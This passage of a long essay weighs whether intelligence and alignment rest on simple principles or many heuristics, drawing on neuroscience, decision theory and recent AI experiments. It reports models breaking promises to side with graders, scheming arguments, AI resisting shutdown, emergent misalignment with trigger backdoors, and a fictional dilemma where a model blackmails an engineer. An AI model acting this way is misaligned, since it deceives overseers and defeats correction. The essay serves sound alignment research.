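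Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested this idea on newborn ferrets. They removed the nerve fibres that normally carry sound towards the auditory cortex, and fibres from the eyes grew in their place. The auditory cortex then developed neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, though the new neurons were arranged in a less orderly way. In a later experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light was visible only to the rewired side, the ferrets generally went to the spout for lights.

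The rewired ferrets are good evidence that what a piece of cortex does depends heavily on its input, but weaker evidence for a single algorithm. They saw less sharply with the rewired side. Auditory and visual cortex also both normally process signals from the senses, and nobody has shown that auditory cortex could take over planning.

Byrnes accepts that the cortex varies. Some regions have three layers and others have six or more, and one map distinguishes 180 areas. He thinks these regions run one algorithm with different settings, so a researcher who fully understood one area would be well on the way to understanding the rest. The transition from three-layer to six-layer regions is also gradual. This would be odd if they ran unrelated algorithms, because a program halfway between two unrelated algorithms usually does nothing useful.

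He also says that his claim about learning from scratch doesn't depend on uniformity, and would hold even if 50,000 parts of the cortex ran 50,000 completely different learning algorithms. But those algorithms wouldn't be a simple core of intelligence. The forecast of a sudden discovery therefore depends on the cortex being fairly uniform, even if the division into two parts does not.

### What fits in a genome

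The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four and takes two bits to specify, so the whole genome holds less than a gigabyte. It can't list every connection in the brain. The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion small neurons called granule cells. If the genome had to specify which of 32 nearby fibres each cell connects to, it would need 5 bits per cell, or 250 billion bits in total. That is about 31 gigabytes, 40 times the size of the genome.

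Byrnes thinks the fine wiring of these cells is random. The corresponding cells in fruit flies are connected differently even in genetically identical flies. The rest of the brain can't use signals from randomly connected cells until it has learned what they indicate, so this is a good argument that much of the brain has to learn from scratch.

The genome's small size is a less convincing argument that the learning algorithm is simple. Just 1% of the genome could hold nearly 8 million bytes of algorithm. That is about 24 times as long as the code for Karpathy's nanochat, a complete small chatbot, which has 8,000 lines of perhaps 40 characters each, or about 320,000 bytes. The genome can also produce specific skills without listing connections, because a short rule can generate a large, regular pattern of wiring.

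One critic of Byrnes objected that the genome understates the algorithm's complexity, because other biological machinery may build parts of the algorithm as the brain develops. DNA is a program run by a living cell, and a program can be short when the machine that runs it supplies much of the information. The objection is fair as a point about the brain's total complexity, but much the same machinery builds livers, and chimpanzees have it too, so it probably contains little that is specific to human intelligence.

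Human achievements also depend on what people learn from each other. Another critic pointed out that no brilliant person is known to have grown up without human contact, and argued that even the right algorithm would achieve little without years of help from adults. Byrnes replied that deaf children in Nicaragua, who had no grammatical language to copy, created a new sign language together. Their example suggests that the brain has a strong capacity for language, which could come from a general learning ability or from one specific to language. Farming is also a smaller leap than Byrnes suggests. Hunter-gatherers were already burning land to attract game and encouraging useful plants to grow, so people could have arrived at farming in small steps, each building on the last.

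### Specialised systems and innate behaviour

Recent atlases distinguish more than 3,000 types of cell in the human brain and about 5,000 in the mouse brain. According to Asterisk, a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory predicts this, because the steering part has to contain many special rules, whereas the learning part can reuse a general design. Counting cell types can't settle whether the brain runs on one algorithm. Having many types might suggest many algorithms, but cells of different types could work together to run one.

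Language gives better evidence of specialisation within the cortex. Evelina Fedorenko and others have used brain scans to identify a network, usually on the left side, that responds strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or memory tests. A separate network becomes more active when almost any task gets harder. Some people with severe damage to their language areas can barely understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems.

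Separate networks can run the same algorithm. Reading is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for it. Yet people who can read have an area that responds to written words, in much the same place in each person. In one study, researchers scanned children before they could read and again three years later. The early connections of this part of the brain predicted where the area for words would form. The area's location seems to have come from innate wiring and its function from learning. The language network could have formed in a similar way.

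The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks AI researchers overestimate the role of learning in general. In an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, he attributes much animal behaviour to structures that animals are born with, and says that people have circuits ready to learn language. In his lecture slides, he gives the example of the gorilla Koko, who learned about 1,000 signs but no syntax, and notes that scientists who train animals must adapt each task to what the animals do naturally.

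Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit. Innate behaviour is compatible with Byrnes's theory as long as the steering part of the brain produces it. He cites a 2023 review in which Blumberg and Adolph conclude that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Two respected books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

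Koko the gorilla is harder for Byrnes to explain. Gorillas have a cortex much like ours, and people taught Koko signs for years. The difference between her language ability and ours could come from the number of neurons or from innate rewards for communicating, both of which fit his theory. It could also come from how the human cortex learns language. The evidence so far doesn't rule out any of these.

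### Fast and frugal heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that people reason with a toolbox of simple rules, each suited to certain situations. One of his examples is "take the best". To guess which of two German cities has more inhabitants, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether either city is the national capital. If the clue distinguishes the cities, the person decides on that clue alone, and otherwise moves on to the next one.

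In 1999 Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared take the best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 sets of real data. On the data used to fit both methods, regression got 77% of answers right and take the best got 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take the best to 71%. Regression has to estimate a weight for every clue, and when there are few examples, some of those weights reflect chance patterns.

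This is good evidence that crude rules can be sensible, but weaker evidence about how the brain works. In experiments, some people use take the best and many don't, depending partly on how much effort it takes to get information. A single learning algorithm could also acquire every rule in the toolbox, just as training produced rules about particular digits in language models. In 2018, Paula Parpart and colleagues showed that take the best and regression can be opposite extremes of one Bayesian model, depending on how strongly the model favours simple answers in advance. Methods between the two extremes usually predicted best. Seemingly separate tools may therefore be different settings of one procedure.

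### What might current AI be missing?

Even if the cortex runs on one algorithm, AI developers may already have something equivalent. A critic of Byrnes cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks current models have captured many of the cortex's secrets. The critic added that several designs very different from the transformer perform about as well, which suggests that most progress comes from scale. Another participant replied that the designs could share a limitation, since developers train them all in much the same way. Byrnes himself says that neurons can't run the standard training method for neural networks as such, but researchers have proposed many ways they might do something similar. It may therefore be hard to tell from the biology whether the two kinds of learning are equivalent.

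Alternatively, what AI lacks may lie outside the cortex. A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, thought that the cortex and language models do roughly the same thing, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. On this account, developers could reach human-level AI by adding components to a language model. Asterisk's essay largely accepts Byrnes's division of the brain but argues that AI researchers have mostly mastered network designs and learning rules, and that the least explored question is which training signals to use. If so, Byrnes could be right about the brain but wrong about the forecast, because a small group is unlikely to discover hundreds of specialised signals all at once.

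Progress since 2025 has made both replies more plausible, because language models have gained many abilities without a new theory of the cortex. But language models train on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, so the brain must learn more efficiently, through a better algorithm, better training signals or both.

### Which of the four claims does the brain support?

Evidence from the brain mainly supports the claim that the learning procedure is simple, at least compared with what it produces. Storing one byte for each synapse would take more than 100,000 times as much space as the genome. The ferret experiments also show that one brain region can learn a job that another normally does. But this evidence doesn't show whether the algorithm would fit on a page or take a million lines, and Byrnes's forecast depends on which is true. A small group might discover a one-page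 algorithm in a single step, but a million-line algorithm would probably require many separate discoveries.

There is little sign that the learned solution is simple. Byrnes expects the learning part of a brain-like AI to contain everything from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for particular kinds of mathematical problem, none of it labelled for researchers. On this point he would agree with much of the heuristics view, even though he believes intelligence has a simple core.

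Human ability seems to be partly general. The same brain network responds to many kinds of difficult task, and damage to it lowers people's scores on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems. But this generality has limits, since damage to the language network mostly doesn't lower those scores, and people can lose language while keeping much of their ability to reason.

None of this shows that an ideal of rationality exists. Evolution could have produced a powerful general learner even if there is no perfect reasoner for it to approximate. Gigerenzer's results show that a reasoner with little data sometimes does better by ignoring some of the available evidence, but a theory of ideal reasoning could account for that.

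## Do AI systems pursue more consistent goals as they become more capable?

The simple-principles view suggests that AI systems should become more coherent as they become more capable, meaning that their choices should increasingly fit one consistent set of goals. On this view, systems approach an ideal of rationality as they improve, and a system whose choices undo each other wastes some of its ability. The heuristics view gives no reason to expect greater coherence, because a larger collection of rules can do more but also contains more rules that may conflict.

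### Trading in a circle

The usual argument that AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable starts with what philosophers call a money pump, in which an agent loses money because its preferences form a cycle. Suppose an agent owns painting A and has 100 coins. It prefers painting B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will always pay a coin to get the painting it prefers. A dealer offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and charges one coin each time. The agent accepts all three offers and has A again, but only 97 coins. After 33 rounds it has A and one coin, although it could have kept the painting and all its money by refusing to trade.

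According to the argument, capable agents will get rid of such preferences because acting on them means losing things the agents want. But agents can protect themselves in other ways. An agent that foresees all three trades can refuse the first, and one that remembers past trades can stop when it is offered painting A again. An AI system may also never be offered these trades, and its preferences will stay cyclic if nothing in its training or use exposes the cycle.

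### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result about choices between gambles. They assumed that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or regards them as exactly equal.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
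- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers one gamble to another, it still does when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third gamble.

They proved that one can then give every outcome x a number u(x), its utility, so that the agent prefers gamble p to gamble q exactly when

Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) > Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ)

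Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome xᵢ under the two gambles. Such an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility. For example, suppose the best of three outcomes has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the agent considers the middle outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.7. The agent must then prefer the middle outcome to a coin toss between the best and the worst, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

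The theorem is about agents that meet the four conditions, and it gives no reason to think that capable agents will meet them. To argue that they will, AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is strictly worse than another available one. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorems exist.

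The weak point is completeness. Suppose someone can't decide between teaching and nursing. If the two jobs were exactly equal to them, an extra £10 a year for teaching would settle the matter, but it doesn't. They prefer teaching with the extra £10 to teaching without it, and have no preference between either of these and nursing. They could swap the better-paid teaching job for nursing, then nursing for the worse-paid teaching job, and lose £10 a year. But they can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down, so after moving to nursing they would stay there. No set of utilities fits these preferences, yet the person doesn't end up with less than they could have had.

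Some readers thought Thornley had attacked too strict a definition of a coherence theorem. They thought such a theorem only has to show that an agent which avoids one kind of self-defeating behaviour has one kind of consistency, and many theorems do that. Another reply to *There are no coherence theorems* was that critics need a stronger case against completeness itself. One could add that the rule makes the nurse act as if they had ranked nursing above the worse-paid teaching job, so their choices start to look like those of someone with complete preferences. These replies support the claim that there is pressure towards consistency, but they don't show that mathematics forces every capable agent to maximise expected utility.

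Rohin Shah raised a different problem in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. An agent can maximise expected utility without pursuing anything we would recognise as a goal. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to all others. To predict that an AI will seek power or resist correction, we have to assume that its utilities concern the state of the world, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Katja Grace replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an inconsistent agent still has a reason to change, because it could get more of what it wants by becoming consistent. We need experiments to find out how strongly this pushes real AI systems towards consistency.

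### Consistent answers from language models

The main evidence for growing coherence comes from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the answers fitted a single utility function. Because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, each outcome x has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the model picks x over y with probability

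P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average about 76% of the time. The formula can't produce a cycle in which a model usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x, so it will fit a model with many such cycles badly.

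Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fitted the preferences of more capable models better, and concluded that language models form increasingly coherent value systems. These values were not always ones the developers would have chosen. Some models, for example, valued the lives of people from some countries more than those of people from others.

A common criticism is that the preferences elicited from language models change with the wording of the question. A model could rank outcomes consistently under each of two wordings but in a different order. It would pass a consistency test under either wording, but a trader could still make it lose money by alternating between them. Forced-choice questions are also a problem, because the model has to pick an outcome even if it cares about neither.

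The trend could also reflect better general knowledge. A model that understands the outcomes better can reproduce more accurately how people usually rank them, which would make its answers more consistent without making it pursue any goal. To show that a utility function guides what a model does, researchers would have to find the same preferences in its actions on long tasks.

### The hot mess hypothesis

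Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, expects AI systems to pursue less consistent goals as they become more capable. He argued (2023) that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

To test it, he asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. According to Anthropic's summary, people judged the smarter entities to be less coherent. The survey was informal and went to people he knew. It also measured opinions, and people may notice inconsistency more easily in a colleague than in an ant because they know much more about what the colleague is trying to do.

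Critics mostly accepted the rankings but questioned what they meant. In the discussion under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one commenter agreed that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but noted that it is also far more capable. Another objection there is that the survey questions mixed at least two notions of coherence. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings. A company whose departments work against each other can still transform an industry and harm people who live near its factories.

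### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later Sohl-Dickstein helped to turn the idea into an experiment. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much individual attempts scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. This ratio is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

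The measure has several versions, and the one based on squared differences is the easiest to calculate by hand. For a question with four options, each answer becomes a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If a model picks the right option 70% of the time and each wrong option 10% of the time, the squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, and the variance is 1 − (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.48. Variance makes up 80% of the error.

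Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern remained when the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, so it was not only an effect of harder questions taking longer. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half was considerably less coherent.

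Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to keep moving towards it over many steps.

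Developers can reduce this kind of incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Larger reasoning budgets also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4. But an AI can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they offer a general argument. A language model can move through a huge number of internal states, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all such systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. But the same reasoning would wrongly suggest that trained models can't add two numbers, since only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems can do that. Training picks out rare systems, so the important question is whether it picks out those with consistent goals.

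### Rare sabotage counts as incoherence

The incoherence score also measures the consistency of a model's goals less well than its name suggests. If a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability p and is otherwise right, variance makes up a fraction 1 − p of its error under the squared version of the measure. An AI that sabotaged its work in the same way, for the same reason, in one run out of a hundred would therefore score 99% for incoherence. The score can also rise when a model improves. If a model used to give the same wrong answer every time and now gives it half the time, its score has risen from 0% to 50%.

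*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar complaint. A highly capable model with a tiny error would count as very incoherent if almost all of that error were variance, but it could still pursue goals that conflict with ours. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as coherent. The critic adds that the "Hot Mess" paper more or less assumes away AI systems that deceive people on purpose.

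So the experiments support a narrower conclusion than the one in the abstract. Models from 2025 had trouble pursuing a goal consistently over long tasks, as one would expect from a network of imperfect rules whose errors accumulate. This is evidence against the idea that capability automatically brings a system close to ideal rationality, but it is little evidence about which goals a system would pursue once it could pursue them consistently.

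Hägele and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that bias can arise because a model misses the objective it was trained on, or because that objective differs from what the developers wanted. They believe the second kind of bias hardly arose in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that it will dominate where it does arise, as models improve and the other errors shrink.

### Models that side with their grader

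Reinforcement learning can create this second kind of bias. Developers use an automated grader to score a model's work, then reinforce the behavior that earned high scores. They want the model to learn to do the task well, but it could instead learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. Nobody can tell which it has learned by watching its behavior as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that developed its abilities but included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other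 learned the reverse. Any difference between the two copies' behaviour then shows how much the model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and the task then turned out to require that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing | Broke it when it believed graders reward honesty | Gap |
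|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared in programming style, such as when graders and users supposedly preferred different ways of writing a loop. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little, so training didn't simply make them more obedient to everyone.

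To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, one each to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership. In short Python tasks, the test identified whom each copy had learned to please. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, the average gap also rose from 33 to 86 points after the same open model learned to cheat for reward. The gap changed much less in a second model with a weaker habit of cheating.

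The late version of o3 kept its promise in one condition and broke it in the other. A single aim, which its developers did not choose, explains both results: doing what the grader rewards. Measuring only honesty would make the model look erratic. This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's behaviour more coherent.

This evidence still comes from one training run. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as dependent on context, so a model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may produce reward-seeking only under certain conditions, which could include how varied the training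 tasks are.

### Why varied training may favour one strategy

A habit can spread during training even if nobody meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such habits with the Price equation, which George Price devised to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. In its simplest form,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the attempt's reward, and bars mark averages. Suppose a model considers what its grader wants in 40% of attempts, and the average reward is 0.9 for those attempts and 0.6 for the rest. The overall average reward is 0.72 and the covariance is 0.072, so the trait's share grows by 0.072/0.72 = 0.1, from 40% to 50%. The share grows whenever attempts with the trait have a higher average reward, even if the trait doesn't cause the difference.

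In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) developed a framework that measures the training pressures behind such changes. It is meant to let researchers test arguments about these pressures that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each training step in which a strategy succeeds multiplies its odds by 1.02. If all 1,000 steps use one environment, a trick that works only there and a general strategy of pleasing the grader both get 1,000 boosts, so whichever was more common at first stays ahead. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets ten boosts, which raise its odds by about 22%. The general strategy still gets 1,000, which multiply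 its odds by about 400 million, so it could start at odds of one in a million and still become the most common strategy.

In the toy model behind the hypothesis, enough variety can also make up for a very low starting probability. One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that this works only if what a model learns in one environment carries over to the others. If a network learns to please the grader separately in each environment, as a pure bag of heuristics would, the general strategy loses its advantage.

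Training on varied tasks favours any strategy that works across all of them, including working out what the user wants. Pleasing the grader works better only where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit, so better graders should help. Dangerous aims other than reward could also spread. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers have overlooked similar motives that are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

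### Does simplicity favour scheming?

The most worrying of these possibilities is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined two arguments that training might produce schemers. The counting argument is that many long-term goals, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, would give a model a reason to behave well during training, while few goals match what developers intend. The simplicity argument is that a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, whereas human values take longer to describe. If training favours goals with short descriptions, it might therefore favour schemers.

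Carlsmith thought a simpler goal would probably save little, and a schemer also has to spend effort working out how to behave in training. He still put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the counting argument would also prove that neural networks can't generalise, since nearly all functions that fit a network's training data fail on new data. Counting the possibilities doesn't help without knowing which ones training is likely to produce. Defenders answered that the count should give simpler solutions more weight, which would correctly predict that networks generalise. But their case then depends mostly on the simplicity argument.

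Belrose and Pope object that this argument treats a network as having a general planner with a separate place for a goal, so that replacing human values with "make paperclips" would shorten the whole description. If goals are instead patterns in a mass of learned habits, as the bag-of-heuristics view suggests, there may be no such place, and a schemer would need extra habits for recognising tests and hiding its intentions. The simplicity argument therefore requires the learned solution to be simple in a particular way, with goals stored separately from everything else. What people find simple is also a poor guide to what a network will learn, as the networks that failed to find Newton's law showed. "Make paperclips" looks short only to a reader who already has a concept of paperclips.

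The results on reward-seeking don't settle this dispute. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish a model that sides with its grader because it cares about reward from one that does so to avoid retraining that would change some other goal.

### Preparing for accidents or for adversaries

People who expect growing coherence prepare for an AI that steadily pursues a wrong goal. Such a system would look for weaknesses in its safeguards and might behave well whenever it thought someone was checking, so developers would need to limit its access and test how it acts when it believes no one is checking. Others expect a hot mess, with failures more like industrial accidents, and would rely on backups, repeated attempts and limits on irreversible actions. Hägele and colleagues favour the second view but also conclude that research on badly specified goals has become relatively more important.

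Precautions that work against random errors can fail against a consistent harmful goal. Suppose three copies of a model vote on each decision, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the copies share a goal that leads them all to the same harmful choice in the same situations, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Repeating a failed task is also a sensible response to random error, but if the failure was rare and deliberate, the next attempt will probably succeed, and the developers may never investigate the one that failed.

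## Does alignment training teach a general disposition or case-by-case behaviour?

Character training works in new situations only if the model has learned a general disposition instead of a separate rule for each case. In 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that when an AI's abilities generalised, its good behaviour would not.

### The sharp left turn

Soares expected that some AI would eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world. It probably wouldn't need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans learned to build rockets without evolution selecting them for it. Its good behaviour, which had looked solid until then, would turn out to be shallow. He called this moment the "sharp left turn".

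Soares argued that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies these lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about counting apples, so very different systems develop the same abilities. Nothing comparable leads their goals to match what developers want, because a system can reason well in pursuit of almost anything. Once a system plans well enough, its plans will take into account that it can't achieve its goals if someone shuts it down. Soares thought this would overwhelm a trained habit of allowing shutdown.

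Soares therefore combines the simple-principles view of ability with something close to the heuristics view of alignment. His argument depends on ability being general and good reasoning having a definite structure, but he expects alignment training to produce only a collection of case-by-case fixes.

His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, which gave people hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand this, they still didn't eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

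Soares said in advance that models answering moral questions well would not reassure him. A technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might an AI that passed certain ability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify those thresholds. He admitted that people who doubt his prediction will therefore probably keep doubting it until it is too late. Experiments on current models can test his premises but not the prediction itself.

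### Replies to Soares

Pope (2023) argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the comparison with evolution fails because human abilities took off for a reason that does not apply to AI. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but this knowledge dies with them, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Culture let humans pass on what they learned, so knowledge could accumulate. AI training has no such bottleneck, because whatever a network learns stays in its weights, and language models already learn from human culture.

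*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of the biology. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, and young orcas learn how to hunt, so passing on knowledge can't be the whole explanation for human success. Another critic pointed out that explaining one jump in ability doesn't rule out jumps with other causes. Pope's argument also mainly concerns how suddenly abilities grow, and an AI's goals could fail to generalise even if its abilities grew gradually.

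Kosoy, whose theory of learning agents aims at proofs of alignment, argued that evolution differs from AI training in another way. Natural selection acts on an organism's behaviour as a whole, through its reproductive success. An AI that plans with a world model can learn separately how the world works, which outcomes are good and what to do. It can test plans for any scenario inside its world model, so its planning should generalise well. Learning which outcomes are good is harder, because what people want is complicated and the examples may contain systematic errors. Kosoy would have the AI infer its user's goals from the user's past behaviour, which the AI can't change to make its task easier. She thought that separating the parts would help alignment generalise, but not nearly enough to solve the problem. Language models may not have such separate parts.

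Ngo asked why an AI should learn to pursue goals coherently as soon as it learns to do science well, even if both skills have the same underlying structure. Matter and energy are also the same thing at a deep level, but learning to produce enormous amounts of energy did not teach people to produce enormous amounts of matter. A one-gigawatt power station has to run for about 25 hours to generate the energy equivalent of one gram of matter. There could likewise be a long period in which AI is superhuman at science but does not coherently pursue goals of its own.

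Ronny Fernandez thought Soares's conclusion could be supported without appealing to evolution. He argued that ideal agency has a short description, so many approximations to it exist and training can easily find one. In his view, training is unlikely to find human values or a willingness to accept correction by accident, because their descriptions are long.

The amount of information needed to specify a general disposition depends on what the network has already learned. Before alignment training begins, a language model has been trained on millions of pages about honest and cruel people. If it already has a concept of a decent person, alignment training may only need to select that concept, which could take very little information. If it also has a concept of a villain, selecting that could also take very little information.

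### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

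The researchers trained other copies to find out which part of the data was responsible. A copy trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. It did not become misaligned either, so the difference must have come from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. A third copy, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted many more of them than the insecure-code model did but rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions.

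In another experiment, a model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. It then gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The misaligned behaviour extended across subjects but depended on the trigger, so a model can have a broad disposition and show no sign of it in ordinary tests.

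### Why the narrow lesson is harder to learn

The insecure-code model could have learned a rule about code and left everything else alone. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why such models don't. They used bad medical advice, which makes even small models broadly misaligned. When they mixed in good advice on other subjects, the model either became misaligned in general or failed to learn the bad medical advice. To get a model that was bad only at medicine, they had to penalise every change in its behaviour elsewhere:

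total loss = loss on the medical examples + β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original model's. β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model learned the narrow solution. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back to the general solution.

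Training probably favoured the general solution for two reasons. For a change in the weights of a given size, the general solution fitted the medical examples better. It also lost less accuracy when random noise was added to the weights. The narrow solution has to produce bad advice and also detect when not to, which requires a more complex mechanism. Weight decay favoured the compact formula over memorised sums in the clock network for a similar reason.

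Soligo, Turner and colleagues also looked for the general solution inside the networks. They subtracted the average internal activity during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones, which gave a single direction. Removing that direction from models fine-tuned on different data eliminated most of their misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to find a feature that responds to morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned one behave better. Training the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore good behaviour. Sparse autoencoders often find features that a network doesn't use, but the effects of strengthening and suppressing this one are good evidence that the networks use it.

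A plausible explanation is that a network learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and fine-tuning changes which of them it imitates. Anthropic has developed such a theory, the persona selection model, to explain why AI assistants behave like people. The theory fits the security class control, because a teacher who writes flawed code on request is not a malicious character.

This counts against a pure bag-of-heuristics view, at least for conduct. A single direction can influence answers about medicine, money and world government, so part of the learned solution is simple. But the misaligned models still gave acceptable answers most of the time, so the new disposition did not fully replace the old one.

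### Teaching the reasons

Good conduct might spread between domains, just as bad conduct can spread from code to politics. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Claude models that had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model reads emails revealing that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

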